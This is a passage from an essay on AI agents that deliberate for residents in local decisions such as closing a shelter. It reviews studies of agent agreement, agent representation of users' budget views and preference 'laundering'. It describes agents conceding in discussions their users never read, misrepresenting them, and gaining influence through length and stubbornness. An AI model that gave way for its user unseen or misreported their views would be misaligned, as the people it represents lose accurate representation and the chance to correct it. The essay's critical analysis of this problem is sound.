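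Agreement didn't mean the agents were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 98.7 percent of the reasoning groups agreed completely, and 74 percent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. When Shao kept the original puzzle but hid the agents' messages from one another, 91 percent of the reasoning groups still agreed, though the agents can't have persuaded one another. A logic puzzle differs from a dispute about a shelter, and Shao reports that agents agreed too little on a subjective task. Still, the study gives a town good reason not to treat agreement among agents as evidence that their users would agree.

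Anthis and colleagues asked 746 Americans how satisfied they were with three ways of helping to divide AI safety budgets. Participants gave 7.6 out of 10 to talking with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent to talk for them, and 6.1 to answering questions from a single AI that then decided alone. Most felt that their agents had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". No participant discussed anything with another human, so the study can't show how agents compare with a meeting between people.

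Participants also changed how they themselves would divide the money, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking directly and 13.9 after sending an agent. People may therefore learn from a discussion that an agent has for them, perhaps by following it. But they also changed their budgets after dealing with the single AI, which held no discussion, and there was no comparison group that answered twice without using an AI. So some of the change may have had nothing to do with other people's reasons.

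In 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that each person gave an agent. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the final budget. Instructing them to use logical argument rather than personal stories made no significant difference, though this comparison didn't measure how good their arguments were. Still, a process in which length and stubbornness increase influence is a poor filter for reasons.

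### Has someone laundered a preference if he never met the reasons?

Suppose one of the fifteen uses such an agent and says in the interview that he despises homeless people and needs somewhere to park. Several things could then happen to his contempt.

| What happens | How the contempt drops out | Has he met the reasons against it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes only about parking | Exclusion | No |
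| He tells the agent to mention only parking | Self-censorship | Not necessarily |
| The agent gives way in a discussion he never reads | Exclusion | No |
| He reads the discussion and changes his mind | Transformation | Yes |

Goodin would count all but the last as laundering. But the case for replacing the designer's filter was that nobody would have to judge the man's preferences for him, and that holds only if he changes his mind or decides for himself to keep quiet. Otherwise the agent has done the clerk's job, following instructions and habits from a developer. If he later votes in a secret ballot, his contempt will affect his vote again, and if the agent votes for him, he may never find out that his contempt didn't count.

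Letting users correct their agents could help, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent that Habermolt hosted, only eight had ever revised one. The platform's records also don't show whether a user revised an opinion because the agent had misrepresented her or because deliberation had changed her mind. Low and colleagues propose asking users which it was. They acknowledge that agents now take part in most of the exchange that is supposed to change people's preferences, and that nobody yet knows how much this exchange changes the people the agents represent.

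Like AI agents, elected politicians deliberate for people who never hear the debate. Representation can reasonably be defended without assuming that voters change their minds, since a representative can explain why she gave way and her constituents can remove her. An AI agent would need some equivalent accountability, and even then its user's preference would be the same as before.

### Fair treatment and better decisions

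On the procedural justification, an AI mediator can help by giving everyone equal time and stating complaints clearly. It can't justify a decision by producing a well-written reason that no official or resident is willing to defend. If the council closes the shelter, the man on the steps needs to be able to ask somebody why, and to get the decision changed if the answer is bad.

Zaghouani proposes some of what this would take. Participants could trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, challenge a clause that misrepresents them, and refuse to ratify the result. Each person would get three challenges a round, with more for people whose views were underrepresented. These protections are sensible, but the fifteen people who despise the shelter's users might also qualify for extra challenges, because procedures that protect minorities don't distinguish them from people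 who need the shelter.

On the epistemic justification, it isn't enough for everyone to endorse a statement, because they can all be wrong, as the agents who agreed on the wrong cards were. Losing rare opinions is a fault here even if their holders don't mind, because a rare opinion may contain a fact that everyone else has missed. A designer's simple rule to ignore contempt might also lead to better decisions than a long discussion that leaves contempt in place, even if nobody consulted the people the rule excludes.

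A system could therefore pass one test and fail the other. To replace a designer's filter on both grounds, its supporters would have to show that:

1. People's own preferences change, in private and for some time afterwards, compared with those of similar people who didn't take part.
2. Good reasons change them more than bad reasons that are equally well written.
3. Summaries represent unusual opinions and awkward writers as well as they represent everyone else, in the judgment of the people concerned.
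4. A different model, prompt or speaking order would usually have led to the same result.
5. The process still works when a real decision depends on it and some participants try to cheat.
6. People can find out how the system treated their views, and can get a human to correct it.
7. On questions with answers that someone can check, the group decides better than it would by voting under the designer's rule.
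8. A demand that nobody could defend to its victims fails even when most of the group shares it.

The trials so far provide evidence mainly about the first and third of these. The eighth is the hardest for any system that selects statements by how many people like them.
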